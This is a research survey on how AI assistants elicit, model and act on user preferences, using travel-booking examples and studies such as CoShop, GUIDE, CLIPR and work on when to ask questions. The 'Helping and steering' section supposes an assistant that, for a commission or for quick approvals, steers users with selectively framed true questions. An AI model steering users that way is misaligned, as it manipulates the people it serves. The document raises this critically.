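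Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref users. Some of that drop would occur with any user who reveals preferences gradually. Results for gpt-5.2 help to separate that effect from the effect of preferences forming during the conversation. It averaged 57.0% when a question was enough for every feature and 27.7% when some features needed an example or explanation. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three domains, and picking at random from a list of search results succeeded at most 1% of the time.

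At best, users ended the conversations with a view on 54% of the relevant features. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but they offered almost no explanations, even though their instructions summarized the three categories. Users often learned nothing new from the examples. In 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the model only repeated features they had already discussed. gpt-5.2 used about a fifth of its questions to confirm something the user had already made clear.

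Saracay and colleagues tried a crude fix, replacing the models' descriptions of example items with complete lists of features. For gpt-4.1-mini, this raised the share of features on which users had a view from 44% to 61%, and the model's success rate from 36% to 46%. The two models given the user's purchase or rating history did worse in all three domains, which is some evidence against using old records in place of conversation. Stronger models might make better use of such records, and the newest ones might also explain more without prompting.

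The benchmark probably exaggerates some difficulties. It categorizes features using statistics from each person's history. A feature becomes a search feature if the person buys items with it much more often than their share of the catalogue would suggest. Rare features and ones the person tends to avoid become credence features. As a result, every simulated reader needs an explanation before forming a view on a book's author, though few real readers would. Another language model labelled the features each message raised, and it identified them correctly for only 74% of questions, so some good questions received no credit.

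In other ways, the simulated users are easier than real ones. Saracay and colleagues assume that one suitable example or explanation is always enough, and that users never forget or revise a preference. A real traveller may need to see several hotels before forming an opinion, and may then change it after reading the reviews.

The model also fixes in advance what each user will come to prefer. If the target sweater is wool, the user will want wool as soon as the assistant explains materials, however it explains them. CoPref users become aware of preferences that the researchers have already assigned to them. Slovic describes a more radical process, in which the question itself helps determine the answer. CoShop can measure whether an assistant teaches its users enough, but not whether it has talked them into a preference.

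### Whether preferences settle

Once a user has formed a preference, it would be useful for an assistant to store it and use it again. In the AAAI conference paper *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied how well people's moral preferences lasted over about two weeks. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption before diagnosis.

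The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. To stop people from recognising the repeats, the program shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions on the screen. People changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

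Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices. Or they might have been tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier choices are better evidence. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

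The researchers split participants at the median on two measures of stability, then trained AI models to predict their choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. Predictions for the less stable group also generally got worse as time passed after training. Part of this may be noise, because no model can predict careless answers, and a model fitted to 60 careless answers will come out different each time.

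Most answers stayed the same, even though few people ever have to decide who gets a kidney. This fits poorly with the idea that people form new preferences for every question. But if a travel assistant relied on stored preferences as unstable as these, between 6 and 20 of every hundred trips it booked might not match what the user would say today. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people whose answers vary. An assistant could mention that the user refused a stop in March and accepted one in May, and ask what changed.

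### Helping and steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also influence which preference they form. The traveller who chose flight B but valued it at €210 shows that changing the type of question can be enough. If an airline paid the assistant a commission on B, the assistant could ask the traveller to choose between A and B. If it earned more from A, it could ask how much each flight is worth to them. Both questions are honest, and the traveller would see nothing wrong with either.

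Even an assistant that earns no commission may encourage preferences it can easily satisfy if its developers train it to get quick approvals. For example, it might explain the risk of separate tickets only when a protected connection is available.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that elicitation always intervenes in how preferences form, since every question has some wording and every list has some order. Doctors face the same problem when they ask patients for informed consent. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that a doctor who explains the options is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rule for telling when helping becomes dominating.

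One difficulty is deciding whether to judge an outcome by the user's earlier or later preferences when they have changed. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest fare to Lisbon. The assistant explains that this fare uses two separate tickets, and the traveller decides to pay €50 more for a protected connection. The explanation made the outcome worse by the traveller's original preferences and better by their later ones. But a sales pitch that frightened the traveller into buying useless insurance would also make the outcome better by their later preferences. An assistant could act only when both standards agree, but then it would have to withhold the explanation about the tickets.

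*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically by comparing eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each definition either allowed influence that people would probably object to or made the system too cautious. A developer can calculate such criteria in a simulation, where the user's preferences are known at every moment, but an assistant helping a real traveller has only a few answers from before and after the explanation.

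Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions instead of a single definition. As they develop, people's preferences should stay coherent, rest on good information and remain free of manipulation. People should endorse their preferences on reflection, and the influence on those preferences should leave people more capable of acting under uncertainty. These aims are broad, and some are much easier to check than others.

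Good information is probably the easiest to check. A developer can compare the airline's rules with what the assistant told the user about separate tickets. Omissions are harder to catch, because an assistant can steer someone using only true statements.

The assistant can check for coherence by asking about the same preference in two ways. If the traveller chooses B but gives a price that implies they prefer A, the assistant can point out the conflict and let them resolve it. This requires an extra question, so it makes more sense for a honeymoon than for a taxi. It also offers little protection against a skilful salesman, because the customers he persuades may still answer consistently.

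Companies can test for manipulation by showing flight A first to half of their users and flight B first to the other half, then comparing the bookings. If 60% book B when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the order determines what at least a fifth of users book. The experiment can't identify those users or show which flight they ought to have had. Someone also has to decide how much influence is acceptable, because the flights always appear in some order and there is no neutral version to compare against.

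If the assistant has made someone more capable, their later requests should show it, whereas approving everything it proposes would not. For example, a traveller who learned about separate tickets in March might ask about them unprompted in May.

Endorsement seems the most natural test, because the assistant can ask after the trip whether the user is happy with the decision, but it is least reliable for constructed preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. A traveller might have been just as pleased with flight A if the assistant had steered them to it.

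It may help that preferences exist at several levels. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and general values, and note that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. The traveller who gave up the cheapest fare after the explanation still wanted to reach Lisbon in time for Thursday's meeting. The assistant can consider whether the new preference serves that goal better than the old one did, and can ask the user the same question. This doesn't work when the goal itself is still open. If a couple can't say what kind of honeymoon they want, the assistant has no fixed goal to check its suggestions against.

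## The case for structured preference models built during the conversation

Once a user has worked out what they want, the assistant has to record it in a form it can use. Supporters of structured models want the assistant to build an explicit model of the user's preferences during the conversation. A language model proposes what might matter to this user, such as sleep, carrying a cello or the risk of a missed connection. The explicit model stores how much each of these matters and how sure the assistant is, and the assistant uses the rules of probability to update it after each answer. Such a model is semi-symbolic because it combines named dimensions or written rules with numerical weights and probabilities. If the assistant instead kept only the transcript and had a language model reread it before each booking, nobody could tell in advance how much a remark about arriving rested would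 count against a saving of €60. If it kept only numerical weights, somebody would have to choose the features before the conversation started.

The main argument for this arrangement is that each half makes up for a weakness in the other. Computed questions can only cover features already in the preference model, whereas a language model can bring up almost anything but may contradict earlier answers and is often poorly calibrated about its uncertainty. If the language model only suggests dimensions and words the questions, its mistakes do less harm, because a bad suggestion appears in the preference model as a named entry. The user can find entries such as "arriving rested: very important" or "never put the cello in the hold" and change them. Because the entries are connected, a single answer or correction can change many of them, so a structured model might need fewer questions as well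 as being easier to read.

### Structures that connect preferences

Decision analysts often arrange a person's aims in a hierarchy, with general aims at the top and measurable features underneath. Each aim has a weight, and each feature has a share of its aim's weight. Multiplying the two gives the feature's weight in the final score. For a trip to Lisbon, the hierarchy might start like this:

| Aim | Weight of aim | Feature | Share | Final weight |
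|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.5 | Total price | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Arriving rested | 0.3 | No departure before 8:00 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| | | No stop | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| | | Quiet hotel | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Reliability | 0.2 | Protected connection | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Suppose the user then explains that they are chairing a conference and need to be alert from the first day. The assistant raises the weight of arriving rested from 0.3 to 0.6 and scales down the other aims so that the total stays at 1. This doubles the weights on departure time, stops and the hotel, and lowers the weight on price from 0.50 to 0.29. One answer has changed the ranking of both flights and hotels, although the user mentioned neither. But if the shares are wrong, for example because this user sleeps soundly on any plane and suffers only from noisy hotels, the same answer will make the assistant pay too much for a direct flight.

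Exceptions belong lower in the hierarchy. If the user later says, "I don't mind an early start when we're going skiing," the assistant can attach an exception to the entry for departure time, so that leaving before 8:00 carries no penalty on ski trips. It shouldn't reduce the weight of arriving rested on every trip. Before each booking, it looks for an exception that fits the trip and uses the general weight if there is none.

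Many users can't supply weights but can easily say which of two things they prefer. In *CP-nets* (2004), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed a structure that needs only rankings, called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each feature has a table that ranks its possible values, all else being equal. The ranking may depend on other features, called the feature's parents. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) gives the example of someone flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. The traveller prefers economy class on a night flight, since it hardly matters where one sleeps, but prefers business class by day for the seat, the food and the wine. Departure time is therefore the parent of ticket class.

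If the traveller also prefers day flights to night flights, these few statements rank all four combinations:

day in business > day in economy > night in economy > night in business

The middle step, which ranks a day flight in the wrong class above a night flight in the right one, follows from the preference for day flights. The other two steps follow from the preferences about class. Boutilier and colleagues note, with some surprise, that preferences about a parent feature take priority in this way even if the user never says so. The program finds the best option quickly by going through the features from parents to children and picking the top-ranked value for each. If only night flights have seats left, it picks economy.

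A CP-net is less useful when every available option has a drawback. It may record that a traveller prefers direct flights and late departures without settling whether a direct flight at dawn beats a later one with a stop. An extension, the TCP-net, lets users add that one feature matters more than another. In an example from *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012), a traveller says that departure time is more important than airline. But neither kind of network records whether business class is worth an extra €900. If two features each depend on the other, the tables may also contradict each other. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014), Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved that once networks can contain such loops, checking for contradictions and checking whether one option beats another are both PSPACE-complete.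 No known method does either quickly in every case.

A hierarchical Bayesian model keeps the numbers and adds uncertainty, with levels for the population, the person and the context. Suppose travellers would pay €40 on average to avoid a stop, with a standard deviation of €30 between people. One person's figure also varies between kinds of trip, with a standard deviation of €10. A new user's answer about a business trip suggests €90, give or take €10. The model combines this with data from other people and estimates €85 for the user's business trips and €81 for their holidays, although the user has said nothing about holidays. If each person's preferences varied more between kinds of trip, with a standard deviation of €30, the estimates would be €87 and €64. How much an answer about one kind of trip affects the estimate for another therefore depends on how consistent people are, which the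 model can estimate from earlier users' answers.

The context level also stores exceptions. If three family trips later suggest that this user would pay only about €20, the second version of the model lowers its estimate for family trips to €21 but barely changes its estimate for business trips, from €87 to €86. For a kind of trip it has no data on, it now estimates €49. The user doesn't have to state a rule, but a screen showing "business €86, family €21" would let them check what the assistant has learned.

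### Language models that name the features

People had to build these structures by hand until language models could name the features. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system in which GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter in a given domain and ranks them by importance. For news articles, one feature was whether the article discussed science. OPEN initially treats each feature's weight as probably close to zero, but allows a wider range for features that GPT-4 ranked higher, since people are likely to differ more on those. It represents its estimate of the user's preferences as a collection of imaginary users, each with ten weights.

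OPEN then calculates which comparison would yield the most information. Each option in a comparison has two of the ten features, which makes 990 possible comparisons. GPT-4 turns the chosen one into an ordinary question and invents an example for each option. A traveller might be asked to choose between a direct flight on a budget airline and a flight with a stop on an airline that serves meals. After the user answers, OPEN gives more weight to the imaginary users who would probably have made the same choice.

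Handa and colleagues tested several versions on news articles, with 39 to 48 people for each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's predictions improved more, or sooner, than those of GPT-4 working alone, whether GPT-4 asked open questions or asked for comparisons. When GPT-4 made predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions, it did worse than OPEN's explicit weights. When those weights made the predictions, comparisons calculated by OPEN also worked better than comparisons generated by GPT-4. So the explicit model helped both in choosing questions and in using the answers.

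Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but their rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's learned weights did. A traveller may know that price matters more than avoiding a stop, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether €60 is too much to pay to avoid one. The wording mattered too, since people who had to interpret the lists of features without GPT-4's help were much worse at expressing their preferences, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

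OPEN can't use free-form answers. This may be a loss, because open questions worked far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions. The list of features also stays fixed throughout the conversation, so OPEN can't add any that GPT-4 left out at the start.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a program that avoids a fixed list of features by keeping beliefs about each item. PEBOL records the evidence for and against every item in a catalogue as two running totals, both starting at 1. It picks an item that looks promising or uncertain, and a language model turns a short phrase from that item's description into a yes-or-no question. A smaller language model then estimates how well every other item fits the answer.

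Suppose PEBOL asks a traveller, "Do you want a direct flight?" and the traveller says yes. The smaller model gives flight B a 95% probability of fitting that answer and flight A 5%. B's totals become 1.95 for and 1.05 against, which raises its expected utility from 0.50 to 0.65, while A's falls to 0.35. Any phrase in a description can become a question, so the developer doesn't have to choose features.

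Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on sets of 100 restaurants, films and recipes, with simulated users who each liked one item. A program scored 1 for ranking that item first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if the item wasn't in the top ten. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged up to 0.27 on restaurants, about the score for always ranking the right one fourth. GPT-3.5, which PEBOL used to write its questions, scored 0.12 when it ran the conversation alone, and the newer Gemini Pro scored 0.17. Gemini Pro came much closer to PEBOL on films (0.15 against PEBOL's 0.18) and recipes (0.16 against 0.17).

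PEBOL's beliefs are less readable than OPEN's weights. A user can see that flight B scores 0.65, but PEBOL has no entry for how much they dislike stops. Tomorrow's flights have no scores until the program compares each one with the user's earlier answers. Irrelevant questions also distort PEBOL's confidence. If B's description doesn't mention wifi and the smaller model gives a probability of 0.5, PEBOL adds 0.5 to both totals, which raises its confidence in B's score even though the answer gave no information about B.

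### A model that grows during the conversation

GUIDE, by Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), is the most complete attempt to combine these ideas. It can ask several kinds of question, accept free-form answers and add dimensions during the conversation. Tiwari and colleagues developed it for choosing investments, but a travel version would follow the same steps:

1. Before anyone uses the system, a developer supplies data on the available options and a survey of people who make similar choices. A program searches the survey for patterns, and the developer reviews them.
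2. The user describes what they want in their own words. For at least two turns, a language model proposes dimensions that might matter, such as "arriving rested".
3. GUIDE then adds what the survey suggests about people like this user. It waits until this point so that the average person's concerns don't crowd out the user's own.
4. Several types of question compete. GUIDE asks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most and updates its beliefs.
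5. It stops when its ranking of the options has become stable. First, however, it asks a few comparisons that are especially likely to overturn its top recommendation.

GUIDE represents the user's possible preferences with 200 samples, each a possible set of weights with its own probability. The weights apply to dimensions that combine measured features. For instance, the dimension "arriving rested" might penalise dawn departures strongly and stops less. If the user picks flight B over flight A, samples that favour B become more probable.

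Free text changes the same probabilities. If a user writes, "I can't function without eight hours' sleep," the language model scores how strongly the remark bears on each dimension and in which direction. GUIDE turns those scores into an update of limited size, so that one emphatic message can't determine the estimate on its own. The limit is a design choice. A proper Bayesian update would depend on how likely people with different weights are to write that sentence, which GUIDE doesn't estimate.

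Some preferences can't be expressed as weights, so GUIDE also stores rules. A hard rule, such as "the cello never goes in the hold", removes every option that breaks it. A soft rule makes samples that conflict with it less probable, depending on the confidence GUIDE assigns to the rule and how badly the sample breaks it. With a confidence of 0.8 and a violation of 0.5, a sample keeps about 45% of its probability before rescaling. If a user has ruled out flights before 8:00 but would otherwise love one at 7:40, GUIDE can ask whether the rule is absolute and what the actual limit is. It turns a hard rule into a soft one if the user's choices keep breaking it.

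In step 4, the candidate questions ask the user to compare options, ask about rules, or ask which of two dimensions matters more. GUIDE scores them by information gain about its ranking of the options. This is more closely tied to the decision than uncertainty about the weights, but it still rewards questions that only settle the order of the worst options. A question about which of two terrible flights is worse could score higher than one with a small chance of changing the booking. GUIDE also adjusts the scores, for example by lowering them for types of question that have recently yielded little information.

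ILASP, a logic-programming tool, finds the survey patterns by searching for a small set of rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. In an example by Tiwari and colleagues, investors aged 55 and over score 12 points below average on a 100-point scale for how far ahead they plan, and 80% of them are below the average. The program writes the rule that older investors have shorter time horizons and gives it a confidence of 0.8. By default, it keeps a rule only if the group differs from the average by at least 10 points and makes up at least 5% of the population. The developer reads each rule as an English sentence and can accept, edit or delete it.

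### What the simulated investors gained

In the test, each system had to recommend one of 75 investment portfolios to five simulated investors, including a young risk-taker and a cautious retiree. Tiwari and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 15 turns each. The table gives average regret. The middle three rows show cut-down versions of GUIDE that could ask only for comparisons.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
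|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| Comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| With survey data | 0.444 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| With survey data and new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

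GUIDE came close to the best portfolio within five turns, a realistic length for a conversation with a busy user. Tiwari and colleagues credit both the survey data and the new dimensions for the strong start. But survey data alone barely changed regret at the first turn (0.444 with it, 0.442 without). The large improvement came when GUIDE could also propose new dimensions. No version had new dimensions without survey data, so the test can't show whether the survey data was needed.

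Full GUIDE got worse after turn 5. By turn 15 its regret had doubled to 0.081, while the version that asked only comparisons but kept everything else was at 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the competition between question types. Late in the conversation, a type that GUIDE hasn't used for a while can look informative, and the answer then disturbs beliefs that were already accurate. They point out that GUIDE would normally have stopped earlier, but they ran every system for 15 turns in this test. At turn 5, full GUIDE was ahead of the comparisons-only version by just 0.004, so the extra question types gained little on average even when they helped.

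The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL also favours GUIDE in ways unrelated to its structure. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. OPEN had to describe each portfolio with ten yes-or-no features generated by the language model, whereas GUIDE had the portfolios' measured features. The simulated investors' hidden preferences were weighted sums of such features, almost exactly as GUIDE assumes.

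Language models alone were stronger baselines. Tiwari and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini question the same investors, using either open questions or comparisons. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for the young risk-taker and the retiree, but Tiwari and colleagues describe it only as competitive for the other three investors. If an ordinary conversation with a strong model produces a similar recommendation, the case for GUIDE depends more on people being able to inspect it.

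### Rules in plain English

CLIPR stores the user's preferences as a numbered list of written rules rather than as numerical weights. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), it starts with a small set of typical requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which the user would prefer. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation hasn't covered yet and asks the user about them. For a travel assistant, the examples might include flights that differ in departure time and number of stops, so the model would ask about those. It writes the rules once it judges that it has enough information or reaches its question limit.

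CLIPR then checks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. If accuracy falls unusually far below its previous average, the language model can look at the failures and ask the user another question. It may then rewrite the rules, but CLIPR keeps the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision.

The main tests covered ambiguous requests to a kitchen robot, tidying a house and fetching objects. A language model played users with fixed preference profiles, and the results are averages over four language models.

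| Method | What it uses | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | Written rules | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE | The interview transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER (better version) | Preferences inferred from corrections | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| No personal information | The request alone | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

GATE had 15 turns of conversation, the same number CLIPR was allowed, so the results suggest that turning an interview into rules can make it more useful. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Rules written by one language model often worked for another, which would let a user keep their rules when they switch assistants.

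Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. On kitchen requests similar to the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On less familiar requests, CLIPR scored 87.3%, which was significantly better than CIPHER but only slightly above GATE's 85.3%. CLIPR could ask further questions when its accuracy dropped, so its advantage may not come entirely from the written rules. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences.

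Turning a user's statements into rules can still change their meaning. In an excerpt from the study, a participant says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR's rule is to avoid it "after lunch". That difference is small for coffee, but a similar shift from "not before 7:00" to "no early flights" could exclude the flight with the best fare.

The check on new rules can also let mistakes through. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 revisions that the language model proposed. But a rule that affects none of the recent decisions leaves accuracy unchanged, so it passes. A mistaken rule about musical instruments could stay on the list for years, until the user travels with one.

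CLIPR's rules also don't include a way to resolve conflicts between them. "Avoid stops" and "keep fares low" both apply to every flight to Lisbon, so the language model has to weigh stops against fares each time. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave uncertainty and more complex conditional preferences to future work. Their method also assumes that preferences are stable and that the user reacts to every decision, but a reaction comes too late if the assistant has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

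### Building a model for an unforeseen task

All these systems work within a domain that somebody has chosen. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build a small model for a situation nobody prepared for. The paper studies human reasoning, not preferences, but an assistant could use the same procedure for an unusual request.

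The output is a probabilistic program, which is code that describes uncertain quantities and how they affect one another. A language model writes it in stages. It first translates the facts and questions into code, leaving gaps for anything undefined. It then describes background knowledge that seems relevant, lists which quantities depend on which, and writes the full program. At most stages it produces several versions, scores them and keeps the best. Standard software, rather than the language model, then calculates the answers.

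Wong and colleagues tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, in which people judged how strong the athletes were and who would win. In the last of three experiments, the stories included details that other participants had made up. The synthesised programs matched people's judgements better than the language model did alone, even when the model reasoned step by step.

A travel assistant could build such a program for someone who has never flown with a cello. It might include the price of a second seat, say €200, and the airline's €60 fee for putting the cello in the hold. If the cello is worth €8,000 and has a 2% chance of being destroyed, the hold costs €220 on average, so the seat is the better choice. If the chance is 1%, the hold costs only €140 on average. The two options cost the same at 1.75%, so the risk of damage is worth looking up. The program could also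 include how much the user would pay to avoid worrying, which is worth asking about.

The language model supplied the 2%, however, and the calculation treats it like any other number. People in the experiments read the same kind of story, so matching their judgements shows that the programs include sensible considerations and combine them sensibly, but not that the model's estimate of how often airlines break cellos is accurate. Unless the assistant shows where each figure came from, the user may mistake a guess for a measurement.

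### Wrong dimensions and prepared data

When a preference model is missing a dimension, it can misinterpret accurate answers. Suppose a traveller with a cello keeps rejecting small propeller planes because the instrument won't fit. A model without an entry for instruments might record a dislike of the regional airline that flies them. It will predict the next few choices correctly, but the assistant will also avoid that airline when the traveller goes to Lisbon without the cello. The user could spot the mistake in a readable model, provided they notice that "dislikes regional airlines" is about the cello.

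A dimension's name can also mislead users. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' examples, a high weight on "risk tolerance" favours low-risk portfolios. A cautious investor who saw "risk tolerance: high" would want to lower the weight, but that would make the recommendations riskier. Users therefore need to see how each weight affects their options, as well as a plain label.

Rules from surveys can arise by chance. Suppose a developer surveys 500 travellers and checks 20 groups on 10 dimensions, or 200 combinations. If each group has 25 people, the smallest size GUIDE accepts by default, and scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points in about 5% of cases, or around nine false rules. A larger survey would produce fewer, and the developer's review may catch the absurd ones, but a false rule that older travellers dislike stops sounds plausible enough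 to pass review. Even a true rule with a confidence of 0.8 is wrong for one person in five, though GUIDE's later questions can correct the error.

GUIDE is also limited in how it can grow during a conversation. It can discover new combinations of features that a developer has already measured, but not new features. Before it accepts a new dimension, it checks that the dimension corresponds to features in the data, that no existing dimension already covers it and that its features don't pull in opposite directions. These checks stop a language model from filling the preference model with vague or duplicate ideas, but they would also reject "room for a cello" if the airline's data had no field for cabin space or extra seats.

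A developer who wanted GUIDE to book travel would need the features of every flight, a survey of travellers and a list of which survey answers indicate which preferences. To cover restaurants or dentists, the developer would have to collect much of this again. CLIPR needs only a set of typical requests, and OPEN needs little more than a description of the domain, but neither is tied to measured data as GUIDE is. GUIDE's preparation is practical for a company that sells thousands of tickets a day, but for a one-off job, such as getting a cello to Lisbon, an assistant would have to build the model from the language model's suggestions and whatever the airline publishes.

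## When a question is worth asking

An assistant booking a flight to Lisbon may not know whether its user would rather save money or time. It can ask now, ask later, book the flight the user probably prefers and say nothing, or book it and report what it did. Researchers disagree about which of these should be the default. The answer depends heavily on how much a question burdens the user. That burden has to be measured, but for any given level of it, the assistant can calculate which option is best.

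### The basic rule

The assistant should ask a question if its value exceeds the burden of asking, both measured in utility. In the earlier example with two flights, the user was price-minded with probability 0.6, and a truthful answer about price and time was worth 0.28. If the burden is 0.1, asking gives an average utility of 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86, compared with 0.68 for booking flight A immediately, so the assistant should ask. If the burden is 0.3, asking gives only 0.66, and the assistant should book A. When 10% of answers are wrong, the question's value falls to 0.222, so it is still worth asking at a burden of 0.1.

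The same rule shows how sure the assistant must be before it stops asking. At a cost of 0.1, the question is worth asking when the probability that the user is price-minded is between 20% and about 86%. Without asking, the assistant should book flight B below that range and flight A above it. The question's value peaks at 0.29, when the two flights look equally good, so at a cost of 0.3 the assistant should never ask.

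### Acting, asking or doing nothing

So far the user has requested a flight. An assistant that looks for chances to help must also consider that the user may not want any. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works through this problem for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

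A travel assistant might face a similar choice when an email invites the user to a meeting in Lisbon and the assistant could reserve a refundable flight. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| Assistant's choice | User wants a flight | User doesn't want a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a flight | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The assistant should do nothing if the probability that the user wants a flight is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 86%, and reserve the flight if it is above 86%.

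Horvitz stresses that these thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program needs to be surer that the user wants help before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act even when it is less sure.

When a question would be more disruptive, an assistant that would otherwise have asked may either act without asking or do nothing. Suppose the user is finishing a report, and an interruption would reduce the utility of asking to 0.7 if they want a flight and 0.5 if they don't. Asking is then never the best choice. The assistant should reserve the flight if the probability that the user wants one is above 57%, and do nothing if it is below. At 70%, it would have asked a user with time to spare, but it now reserves the flight without asking.

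Often the assistant can wait before asking. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on an email before they opened the scheduling tools, and found that they generally took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. His program, LookOut, delayed its offers of help to match. If a user ignored a question, the program apologised and withdrew. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week rather than guess. The paper explains how to set thresholds but doesn't compare users with and without these features, so it doesn't show how much they help.

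When fares are rising, waiting to ask a question raises the price the user pays. If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 0.1 now and 0.03 at lunch, the assistant should wait only if it expects to lose less than 0.07 by waiting.

### Acting first and reporting afterwards

If a booking can be changed, the assistant can make it first and let the user object. Suppose it books flight A on a fare that allows free changes and sends the user a message. Reading the message lowers the user's utility by 0.02. A time-minded user replies, which lowers it by another 0.1, and gets flight B. The average utility is 0.90, compared with 0.86 from asking first, because the 60% of users who are price-minded don't need to reply.

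However, this works only if users read the messages. If they miss half of them, the average falls to 0.79, because a time-minded user who misses the message is left with flight A. Reporting afterward does better than asking first only if the user reads more than about 82% of the messages. If the ticket is non-refundable, the message comes too late to help.

Programmers already supervise agents in this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent run without approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts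 working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). Some stops had nothing to do with preferences, such as the 12% in which the agent needed a password or other access.

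In 32% of user interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. A well-chosen question might have prevented some of these interruptions. Claude sorted the sessions into these categories, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The published figures count questions but don't show whether the answers changed what the agent did. Programmers can also test and undo most of an agent's work, so their habits may be a poor guide for agents that buy plane tickets.

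### Letting a language model apply the rule

Horvitz's thresholds need probabilities and utilities, some of which designers or users had to supply. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model at each turn estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it generates possible answers and estimates the probabilities again given each one. The program calculates the question's value from these estimates and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

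Whether another question is worth asking depends on what is at stake, which a simpler agent ignores if it just keeps asking until it is, say, 90% confident. Dong and colleagues compared a game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point with a diagnosis task in which naming the right illness earned 10. Each question deducted 0.05 points in both. In the diagnosis task, their agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped.

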